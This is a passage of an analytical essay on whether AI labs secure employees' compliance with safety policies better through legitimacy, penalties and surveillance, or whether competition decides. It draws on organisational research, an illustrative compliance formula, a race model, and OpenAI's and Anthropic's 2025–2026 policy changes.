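Legitimacy was the strongest predictor in every row of the table except the first, where officers who shared their organisation's values reported doing their job well. Incentives and sanctions were clearly linked only to soldiers' willing deference. Tyler and colleagues concluded that appealing to values is more effective than using incentives and sanctions.

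The comparison was not quite fair to deterrence. Four questions covered incentives and sanctions: how much good work raised a person's pay, how much poor work lowered it, how much being caught breaking a rule would hurt, and how much the supervisor would care. None covered how likely the person was to be caught, which is the part of deterrence with the best evidence behind it. Among the soldiers, answers to these four questions were also much less consistent with one another than answers about legitimacy, and such inconsistency tends to hide a real link. So the low numbers for incentives and sanctions are reasonable evidence against relying on severe penalties or pay, but not much evidence about audits, which raise the chance of being caught.

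The theory also fitted some groups much better than others. An overall model explained 54% of the variation in rule-following among soldiers, 23% among city police and only 13% among federal agents. The researchers suggest that values matter most where controlling the use of violence is central to the job, but acknowledge that the groups differ in many other ways. Lab staff are probably more like the federal agents than the soldiers, because they do specialised work and many are highly educated. In the law enforcement sample, more educated people reported somewhat less rule-following of all three kinds. This is only a loose guide, but it suggests caution about applying the figures for soldiers to engineers.

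Tyler and colleagues also tested an earlier step in the theory, that fair procedures build legitimacy. People who saw their organisation's procedures as fair were more likely to see it as legitimate, while pay, favourable outcomes and a fair distribution of rewards had no clear link with legitimacy. Respectful treatment by a direct superior was much of what made procedures seem fair. But procedural justice and the other factors together explained only 11% of the variation in legitimacy among law enforcement officers and 19% among soldiers. They explained 52% and 44% of the variation in value congruence.

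These surveys suggest that the link from fairness to legitimacy is weaker than Tyler's general statements imply. A lab that improved its procedures might do more to convince staff that the company shares their values than to make them feel bound by rules they dislike. Whether they feel bound may also depend a good deal on upbringing, training and temperament. All of these findings are correlations from a single round of questionnaires, so they don't show whether legitimacy causes rule-following at all.

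### Adding obligation to the formula

Tyler doesn't express his theory as a formula, but it is easy to add obligation to the one for deterrence. A person then complies when

g < p × L + m

where m is felt obligation, measured in money. It is the largest gain she would turn down because she feels bound by the rule, even if she were certain that nobody would ever find out.

In the earlier example, where the engineer gains $50,000 by skipping the rerun and her expected loss is $20,000, she now reruns the test even when nobody is watching if m is more than $30,000. If she were sure that nobody would check, m would have to be more than $50,000.

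The new term, m, matters most for breaches that are hard to detect, such as running a quick, weak test. Her expected loss from running one was only $10,000, so she does the test properly only if her sense of obligation, m, is worth more than $40,000 to her. If it is worth $45,000, the lab needs no further audits, because her obligation doesn't depend on what the auditor can see.

An engineer testing a model knows things the auditor doesn't, such as whether she stopped trying once the score looked reassuring. A lab can therefore ask her to make an honest effort to find out what the model can do, even though this would be nearly useless as a rule for auditors to enforce. If she accepts the duty, she can apply it to a new kind of model that nobody had imagined when the lab wrote the policy.

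Adding m to the expected loss is a simplification. In his 2009 lecture, Tyler cites evidence that people with strong values give less weight to risk, or none. Such people may never do the calculation. Obligation can also differ between parts of the same task. The engineer may feel bound to run the test but think that the number of attempts is up to her, so m is high for skipping the test and close to zero for doing it badly. If the lab raises p or L, m may also fall, because heavier surveillance may weaken people's own reasons to comply.

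### Trusted leaders and pointless rules

The formula has a single m, but an engineer can feel bound by a policy and not by her manager, or the other way round. Tyler and colleagues measured legitimacy among the police officers and soldiers with 12 statements. Five are about the organisation's rules and policies, such as whether people should follow rules they think are wrong, and seven are about obeying or respecting a supervisor. Combining them makes sense where supervisors want people to follow the rules, as they probably usually do. But the combined score doesn't show what happens when a supervisor and a rule conflict.

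An engineer may trust her leaders and still find a particular rule pointless. She will follow it anyway if her sense of obligation is strong, but if it is only moderate, her adherence may depend largely on the rule itself. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry, 2018) points out that researchers have paid less attention to the features of rules than to the people and organisations around them. It finds that people follow rules more when the rules are written down and applied consistently. So if a lab has only an informal understanding that engineers should rerun tests after "big" changes, and each team applies it in its own way, adherence may be poor even if everyone admires the lab's leaders.

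Conversely, an engineer who has lost faith in the chief executive may still run every evaluation carefully because she cares about what it will find. Value congruence with her own team could help explain this. Her care benefits testing, but the lab can count on her only where she agrees with the policy. She might test a model carefully and still ignore a confidentiality rule that she thinks protects the company's image.

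### Loyalty and bad orders

Legitimacy can also work against a safety policy. Suppose the engineer's obligation to the policy is worth $45,000 to her. Together with her $20,000 expected loss, this outweighs the $50,000 she would gain by skipping the rerun. Then her manager, whom she respects, tells her to use the old result. If her obligation to him is worth $25,000, subtracting it leaves m at $20,000. The right-hand side of the formula falls from $65,000 to $40,000, and she skips the rerun. She may also expect a smaller penalty because she was following an order, which would reduce the total further.

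In this example the manager changes how strongly she feels bound, but he may also change how she thinks about the act. Tyler quotes the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, who call legitimacy "authorization". In their account, once people accept that someone else has the right to decide, they stop judging for themselves whether an action is right, and a duty to obey replaces their ordinary morality. Tyler and colleagues describe armies deliberately using this. Many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and training helps them overcome this partly by presenting violence as approved by legitimate authorities. Yet the US Army's leadership manual praises a soldier in Vietnam who threatened force against his own comrades to protect civilians. The army wants soldiers who obey but also know when to refuse, and it isn't obvious that the same training can produce both.

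A lab has a similar difficulty with escalation, or passing a safety concern to someone with the power to act on it. One of the 12 statements is that people should usually defer to a supervisor even when they could ask others to change the decision. An engineer who strongly agrees gets a higher legitimacy score but is presumably less likely to report a missing test to the safety team. The same questionnaire also counts unquestioning obedience towards willing deference. Some of what Tyler and colleagues measured as good conduct would therefore be a risk for a lab that wants to hear about problems.

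Coworkers can add to the pressure to go along with questionable practices. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues describe research suggesting that people may see those who object as less warm than those who comply.

In three experiments, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) tested the idea that reactions to an objection depend on the objector's rank, because people expect the powerful to object and the less powerful to comply. If so, a junior engineer who refuses to use an old result may face insults, pressure or unfriendliness, even though her colleagues would accept the same refusal from the head of safety.

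Good managers make this harder to avoid. Respectful treatment by a direct superior was an important part of what the police officers and soldiers meant by fairness, so a considerate manager will probably earn a lot of loyalty. That manager may also have the most to lose from a late launch. Tyler and colleagues acknowledge a related worry from sociology, that close working groups can develop their own norms that make breaking the rules seem acceptable.

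In his 2005 article, Tyler mainly assumes that leaders want their employees to follow the rules. He sets aside companies whose leaders create an unethical climate for their own profit, and says that knowing how to build an ethical culture is of little use if top managers don't want one. For those companies, he looks to outside lawyers, accountants and government regulators, whose values may come from their own organisations.

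## The case for using both, and the risk that penalties weaken willing compliance

A lab can try to be fair and strict at once. In the formula g < p × L + m, the expected penalty (p × L) and felt obligation (m) add up, so raising either one makes compliance more likely, as long as it doesn't lower the other. Several experiments suggest that penalties and surveillance can weaken people's own reasons to comply, an effect known as crowding out. Others suggest that a well-designed penalty can strengthen those reasons.

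### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

The best-known combined approach comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book by the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite on how government agencies should deal with companies. They want regulators to begin by explaining and persuading. If a company keeps breaking the rule, regulators issue warnings, then impose fines, and eventually take away its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Starting with punishment would antagonise companies that were willing to cooperate, but persuasion works better when companies know that penalties will follow if it fails.

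A lab could treat the engineer with the missing rerun in the same way. The first time she relies on an old result, someone from the safety team explains why the policy requires a new one and asks what got in the way. She gets a formal warning for a second breach and loses a bonus or her job for a third. This approach suits breaches that come from confusion, such as those Anthropic traced to its unclear evaluation interval, because the lab learns that the rule is unclear before it punishes anyone.

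The approach is weaker where breaches are rare, hidden or very harmful. A lab can't respond to a first breach it never notices, and weak evaluations are hard to notice. An engineer may make only a few important testing decisions a year, which leaves little room for a series of gentle responses. Copying a model's weights is too serious a breach for a friendly conversation to be the first response.

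The psychologists Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl proposed a similar combination for taxes in 2008, which they called the "slippery slope" framework. A tax authority can get enforced compliance through power, which is its ability to catch and punish evaders, or voluntary compliance through trust, which is people's belief that it is competent and works for the common good. When both power and trust are low, people slide towards paying as little as they can. When trust is high, extra power adds little, because most people are already paying.

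Kirchler and colleagues also expect power and trust to affect each other. Honest taxpayers may trust an authority more when it catches evaders, and less when it treats them as suspects. This seems sensible, but the framework is compatible with either result, so a lab can't use it to predict how a particular penalty will affect trust.

### Punishing cheats to reassure everyone else

Penalties may raise m because many people are willing to cooperate as long as others do. An engineer who spends two days on a rerun may lose standing to a colleague who skipped his and launched on time. Suppose her m is $40,000 while she believes her colleagues run their tests, but $15,000 once she believes that half of them don't. If skipping the test would gain her $50,000 and carries an expected loss of $20,000, she reruns it in the first case and skips it in the second. Visibly disciplining the colleague may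 keep her m at $40,000 without threatening her.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let members of small groups pay into a shared fund that benefited everyone, including those who paid nothing. Contributions dwindled over repeated rounds when players could not punish each other, but rose when players could spend their own money to fine people who gave too little. Some of the rise must have come from deterring people who would otherwise have given nothing, and it is hard to tell how much came from reassuring the rest.

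The review *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* describes contrary findings, in which sanctions undermined people's trust in one another's motives. Before a lab introduces penalties, an engineer can assume that her colleagues run their tests because they care about the results. Afterwards, she may think they do it out of fear and expect them to stop whenever nobody is checking.

Whether a penalty reassures staff or weakens their willingness to comply probably depends on what they already know. If everyone has watched someone who cheated get promoted, punishing that person is reassuring. If nobody on a team suspected any cheating, staff may take a new penalty as a sign that managers have found a lot of it.

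### People with strong and weak moral objections

Penalties also seem to matter more to some people than to others. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives short descriptions of a manager who fixes prices, pays a bribe, manipulates sales figures or breaks pollution rules. They varied the details of the company and the situation. The participants said how likely they would be to do the same, what punishment they would expect, and how wrong they thought the act was.

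Among people who thought an act seriously wrong, the threat of punishment made almost no difference to what they said they would do, but it mattered for those with weak moral objections. The formula gives the same result, because an engineer whose m is $60,000 will turn down a $50,000 gain whatever the chance of being caught. The fundraising callers loosely fit this pattern too, since those who thought well of their employer took less advantage when the checks seemed to stop.

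This is good evidence for using both approaches, since an organisation needs something to restrain people who don't share its values. But a lab can't neatly divide its staff into those who share its values and those who don't. An engineer may be horrified by the idea of leaking a model's weights and see nothing wrong with using an evaluation that is a week out of date. For her, penalties would be unnecessary for the first rule but useful for the second. Penalties probably have the most effect on compliance with rules that look like paperwork, even among people who care a lot about safety.

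Paternoster and Simpson's respondents predicted their own behaviour in imagined situations. The study also compared people who already held different views, so it can't show how an employer's new penalty affects someone's moral objections. Applying penalties to everyone does a lab little harm if they are just unnecessary for people with strong objections, but it could do considerable harm if they weaken those objections.

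### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. After 12 weeks, they dropped the fine without giving a reason.

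| Period | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The average number of late arrivals per centre more than doubled at the centres with the fine, and it didn't fall again when the fine ended. The simple deterrence formula predicts the opposite. Uncertainty about being caught can't explain the result, because a late parent always met the teacher who had waited.

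Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents learned something from the fine. Their contract didn't say what would happen if they were late, and they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were late too often. A fine of $2.70 suggested that nothing worse was coming. Parents seem to have tested this gradually, which fits the slow rise in late pickups over several weeks.

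The second explanation is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour and didn't want to take advantage of her. Once the centre charged for the extra time, they could think of it as a service and buy as much as they liked. The price was reasonable, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. On this account, removing the fine just made the service free.

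Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. The first lowers L in the formula, while the second lowers m and is the only one that involves crowding out. A lab could lower L without affecting anyone's conscience. Suppose an engineer vaguely fears that skipping a test could get her fired, and the lab then publishes a list of penalties that sets the fine for a first missed test at 2% of her bonus. The lab means to look strict, but it has told her that the risk is smaller than she thought. It could avoid this by stating that serious or repeated breaches may still end in dismissal.

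Fines don't generally have this effect. A French city later fined parents for the same thing and got the opposite result. The city had involved parents in the planning, and it justified the fine by the trouble that delays caused staff rather than by their cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and with family income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. In online surveys about the Haifa situation and a similar one involving income tax, respondents said that fines would make them behave better, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fines ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' behavior in Haifa, but a lab has no reason to assume that every penalty will make things worse.

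### From an ethical question to a business one

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick studied the change of meaning more directly in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Their participants played manufacturers who had agreed to limit pollution, though doing so cost them money. Those who faced a small chance of a small fine for breaking the agreement kept to it less often than those who faced no penalty. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

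A stronger penalty did better than a weak one, because people who saw the choice as a business decision considered how much they could lose. A weak penalty therefore makes people weigh the consequences but gives them little reason to comply. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar result with rewards. They paid students a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test and promised some groups an extra payment for each correct answer. The group offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worst, even compared with students who weren't offered extra pay.

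The important change may be that staff start to calculate whether complying benefits them. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2024) ran an online game about dividing money in which players didn't know some of the payoffs but could find them out. Players thought this information important when there was no rule about what to do, but when there was a rule, they followed it without looking. An engineer who treats the safety policy as such a rule never works out whether she would gain by skipping a test, so the formula with m in it describes her badly. Announcing a small penalty may lead her to make that calculation for the first time.

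This kind of obedience has a drawback for a lab, however, because someone who follows a rule without considering the consequences may also run a required test without asking whether it is any good.

### Surveillance as a sign of distrust

Checking on people can affect their willingness to comply, even with no penalty attached. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students as principals and agents, roughly like employers and employees. Each agent had 120 points and decided how many to give the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum or leave the agent free to choose.

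Agents gave an average of about 23 points when the principal left them free and about 17.5 when the principal required at least 10. Many took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters set the same minimum for everyone than when a principal chose to impose it. They apparently minded what the principal's choice implied about them more than the limit itself.

The size of this effect is doubtful. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the versions with low and medium minimums, using 364 students from varied backgrounds, and the results "largely conflict" with the original ones. Control still reduced goodwill in most cases, but only slightly. That loss could easily be worth accepting if the minimum also stops the least cooperative people from giving nothing. Tyler and Blader's national survey of American employees also casts doubt on the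 effect, because those who felt closely watched said they followed rules more, not less, when nobody would know.

For a lab, whether a check applies to everyone or singles someone out may matter more than the amount of checking. An engineer has no reason to feel insulted by a rule that everyone, including the head of research, needs a second person's approval to access model weights. She might well feel insulted if her manager started reviewing only her work. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its activity logs for suspicious conduct falls between these cases, since the search covers everyone but its stated aim is to find disloyal insiders.

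### The engineer under heavier surveillance

Suppose the engineer would gain $50,000 by skipping the rerun, her expected loss from the penalty is $20,000, and her sense of obligation is worth $40,000 to her. The expected loss and the obligation add up to $60,000, which is more than the gain, so she reruns the test. The lab then doubles its surveillance, which raises the chance of catching her from 2% to 4% and her expected loss to $40,000. But she resents being watched and starts to see the rule as management's problem, and the value of her obligation falls to $5,000. The total is now $45,000, which is less than the gain, so she skips the test.

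The surveillance raised her expected loss by $20,000 but lowered her sense of obligation by $35,000. She would still have complied if her obligation had stayed above $10,000, so surveillance can crowd out some obligation and still improve compliance. The lab could also have raised the chance of detection to 10%. Her expected loss would then have been $100,000, and she would have rerun the test however little she cared about the rule.

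Heavy surveillance looks worse for duties that auditors can't easily check. Suppose she is also testing a less important model, and that testing it badly would save her $30,000 worth of time and trouble. As in the earlier example, an auditor who opens the file has only a 10% chance of recognising a weak test and getting a penalty imposed.

| Situation | Gain (g) | Expected loss (p × L) | Obligation (m) | Prediction |
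|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the rerun, 2% of files audited | $50,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Reruns it |
| Skipping the rerun, 4% audited | $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | Skips it |
| Skipping the rerun, 10% audited | $50,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | Reruns it |
| Testing badly, 2% audited | $30,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 | Tests properly |
| Testing badly, 10% audited | $30,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | Tests badly |

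When the lab audits 10% of files, the employee files every rerun, but she no longer makes an honest effort to find out what the model can do. A lab that judged its audits by the number of missing tests would think they had succeeded.

Reversing the policy might not help either. If the lab goes back to auditing 2% of files and her obligation stays at $5,000, the total is only $25,000 and she still skips the rerun. The Haifa parents kept coming late after the fine ended, and researchers have seen hand-washing decline in hospitals that stopped monitoring it.

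These amounts are invented, and no experiment has measured how much surveillance lowers AI engineers' sense of obligation. The example shows how more checking could reduce compliance at a lab, but the modest effects in repetitions of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment suggest a much smaller loss than the drop from $40,000 to $5,000.

### What makes a penalty support obligation

The most useful clue comes from an experiment that changed who received the fine. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who then didn't do it kept the payment but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some a low fine, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. All fines went to the partner.

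The researchers had also measured how much participants cared about other people's interests. The fines made caring participants do less of the work and selfish ones do more, so average performance was the same in all three groups. In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and caring participants complied more than those who faced no fine. A fine paid to the partner looked like fair compensation for the extra work, so a decent person could pay it with a clear conscience, whereas a fine paid to the experimenter did not compensate the partner and could only be a punishment.

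Labs rarely fine their staff, but they can easily create a penalty that works like compensation. If a team could skip a required test by giving the safety team some of its computing budget, its members might feel they had made up for skipping it. A formal reprimand is harder to see as compensation. If most of a lab's staff joined because they care about safety, a badly designed penalty could also do more harm there than in a group where selfish and caring people balance each other out.

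A token penalty also seems to be worse than either no penalty or a substantial one. But a substantial penalty is fair only if people know what the rule requires. In one experiment with 374 participants, punishment combined with a clear code of conduct reduced people's unethical intentions when their peers behaved badly, but punishment could be counterproductive when the rule was implicit or missing. If a lab punishes an engineer for not retesting after a "significant" change when nobody has defined "significant", her colleagues will probably learn to fear the safety team without learning when to retest.

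Explaining a penalty as a response to harm may also help, as it perhaps did in the French city, but wording alone may not have a lasting effect. In a game about contributing to a group, small payments that marked certain behaviour as good for everyone increased cooperation only for a while. The effect lasted longer when the organisers presented the payments as a neutral change in price, which suggests that treating a fine as a price is not always the problem.

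Chui and Grieder, who study workplace investigations, suggest that a system of investigations and penalties should ideally prevent wrongdoing, influence people's moral views, and encourage them to report problems and help each other. By this demanding standard, a lab would have a poor system if its audits eliminated skipped tests but made engineers reluctant to discuss weak tests.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

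OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases combine several of these methods in one procedure. In its introduction to the guidelines, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, a safety case should cover how the training discourages misaligned behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.

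After the training team has written its safety case and answered a colleague's dissent report, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of training are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this.

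The dissent report is the part closest to the legitimacy account, because it guarantees objections a hearing and a reply. It may also protect the person who objects. Colleagues tend to react badly when a junior employee objects unexpectedly, but here OpenAI has given someone the job of finding faults. This protection depends on staff trusting it, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Staff will also notice whether a dissent ever changes a training plan. If the team's replies become a formality, the procedure could damage legitimacy more than having no dissent report.

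The vetoes require several people to agree to a run, so an executive who wants to hurry can't simply overrule the head of safety. This doesn't rely on fear or obligation. How much it adds depends on how independent the reviewers are, since three executives with the same launch date in mind may be little better than one.

The automatic pauses for unanswered alerts have several features that seem to make a penalty effective. They apply to every team, follow a missed alert quickly and don't require anyone to accuse a colleague. But acknowledging an alert is enough to prevent the pause, so an engineer on a busy night could do that, keep the run going and leave the investigation until morning. Since a pause delays the whole team, she might even feel she was doing her colleagues a favour, much as managers in Huo and Sooy's experiment chose minimal compliance when a coworker would share the fine.

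Performance reviews are the only sanction here in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI has rightly aimed them at the leaders responsible for a training run, who set its schedule and whom a penalty for junior staff would miss. Whether the reviews deter anyone depends on how much safety counts in them. If a weak safety case costs a vice president 5% of her bonus and a late model costs her 20%, she can treat the 5% as the price of releasing on time. A failing safety rating that no commercial success could offset would be harder to treat as a price.

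To help catch weak arguments, OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, and wants unalterable records of what models do during training, testing and internal use. If someone discovers a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run. During an investigation of a serious incident, employees can apply to see the raw records, and OpenAI says it will publish the findings afterwards. Staff who can see the evidence can better judge whether the company treated people fairly, which should help or hurt legitimacy depending on what they find.

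卜 reports that OpenAI expected to keep revising the guidelines after publishing them. That is uncomfortable for people whose performance reviews depend on the guidelines, because a leader could carefully follow September's version and be reviewed against November's. Ayres and Braithwaite's order of steps seems right for this period, with explanation and correction first, and consequences for pay once the rules have settled.

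## The case that leaders and competition decide

Reviewers at OpenAI can veto a training run only as long as the company keeps the rule that gives them that power. Leaders at the big labs have a lot of freedom to interpret and rewrite their own safety policies, and they watch their rivals closely. Some people conclude that the motives of ordinary staff hardly matter, because conscientious engineers will carry out whatever policy their lab has, and competition will determine what that policy requires.

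OpenAI and Anthropic are open about how much their leaders decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision on whether a model's risk assessment is good enough. An engineer could run her evaluation carefully, report an alarming result and see the model released anyway, perhaps without anyone breaking the policy.

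### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why competitors might cut safety even though a disaster would hurt them too. The paper appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

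A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

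(s × e) / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. The teams gain nothing from this danger, because they all cut safety equally and each still has a one-in-n chance of winning, the same as if they had all chosen s = 1.

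Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
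| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. A higher μ makes it less likely, because a team then gains little by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the danger increases when everyone knows every team's capability. The leading team then sets its safety level, s, to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. At full enmity, a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses s = 0.1, while a team that is far ahead can be more careful. In 2013, the three researchers thought the case without this knowledge was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now compare test scores at every major release, so the last column is probably the better guide.

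Safety measures do slow real labs down. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 added about 20% computing overhead, which a less careful rival could use for training.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which leaders don't slow down, however large the possible catastrophe, because a lab that holds back would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused. Armstrong and colleagues are a little less pessimistic, since teams in their model usually stop cutting safety before it reaches zero.

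The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, the race happens once and the winner takes everything, whereas real labs fall behind and catch up over successive releases. Each team is also a single decision-maker with no staff, so the model can't show that staff motives don't matter.

### The engineer after a rival's launch

In the running example, competition raises the engineer's gain from launching on time. Skipping the rerun was worth $50,000 to her before a rival released a strong model. Now her shares will lose value if her lab looks slow, and her manager is more anxious, so her gain (g) has risen to $70,000. She reruns the test only if her expected loss (p × L) plus her sense of obligation (m) exceeds $70,000.

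| Expected loss (p × L) | Obligation (m) | Total | When g = $50,000 | When g = $70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Reruns it | Skips it |
| $20,000 | $45,000 | $65,000 | Reruns it | Skips it |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | Reruns it | Reruns it |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | Skips it | Skips it |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | Reruns it | Reruns it |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 | Reruns it | Reruns it |

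With an expected loss of $20,000, she now needs a sense of obligation worth more than $50,000 to comply. If it stays at $40,000, the lab could raise the chance of detection from 2% to just over 3%, provided that the extra checks don't make her feel less obligated. Neither change is large, so a lab that had some margin before its rival's launch could withstand the added pressure. This counts against the idea that competition simply overwhelms the motives of staff.

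The rival's launch may also lower the total. A manager who badly wants to release the model is less likely to punish someone who skipped a test to keep the release on schedule. The engineer may tell herself that the world is safer if her comparatively careful lab stays ahead, and feel less bound by a rule that slows it down. If her expected loss from punishment fell from $20,000 to $10,000 and her obligation from $60,000 to $50,000, the total would fall from $80,000 to $60,000 and she would skip the test.

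Rewriting the rule has a more complete effect. Suppose the lab responds to its rival by no longer requiring a rerun after minor changes. An auditor has no breach to find, so p × L is zero. The engineer felt bound by the lab's rules, which now allow her to use the old result, so m is zero too. Any gain from skipping the rerun is then enough for her to skip it. Someone with great respect for the lab's authority has as little reason to rerun the test as someone who only feared being caught. Someone who agrees with the test might still run it, but she would have to explain to her manager why she was delaying a launch for something nobody required.

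### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements in that area. It reasons that the other developer would already have increased the risk, and that OpenAI's safeguards could then do less to reduce it.

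The company's conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions.

In the race model, each team gains by being slightly less careful than the others, and the others respond in kind. A company that keeps to OpenAI's clause can weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but it must stay more protective than that rival. Two companies with the same clause therefore could not push each other's safeguards towards zero. But the safeguards of a third company without the clause could become the minimum for everybody.

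The condition about overall risk gives less protection. Once one poorly guarded model can help people make a weapon, a second may add comparatively little danger. OpenAI could therefore find this condition easiest to meet when its rival has behaved worst, and OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether it had been met.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic changed more in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. That commitment applied whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to provide regardless of its competitors,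 and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to adopting alone.

Anthropic called its reason a "collective action problem". It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged this had not happened yet.

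Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide some protections. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

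Anthropic had left the higher levels of protection largely undefined. It says it could have kept the old structure by making those levels easy to reach, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Setting easy levels would have been minimal compliance by a whole company, and openly weakening a promise seems better than keeping it in name only. However, Anthropic dropped its commitment before reaching those levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused.

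Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both concern highly capable models, meaning those that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, which leaves the most dangerous case to judgment. This is much like the race model, where a team's safety depends on its lead.

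The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't make that judgment alone. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other companies already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Report how its rivals' models and protections affected its reasoning.

The older policy did influence what Anthropic built. The company says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which were among the protections it activated in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the matching security standard so that the standard no longer covered theft of a model by skilled employees. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may well be right, but when a company revises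 a standard in the month it takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or dropped an inconvenient requirement. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to cover the company's legal duties and left its Preparedness Framework unchanged. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, so the law's fines apply to breaches of it.

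Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, calls the new framework "watered-down". The two texts differ as follows:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
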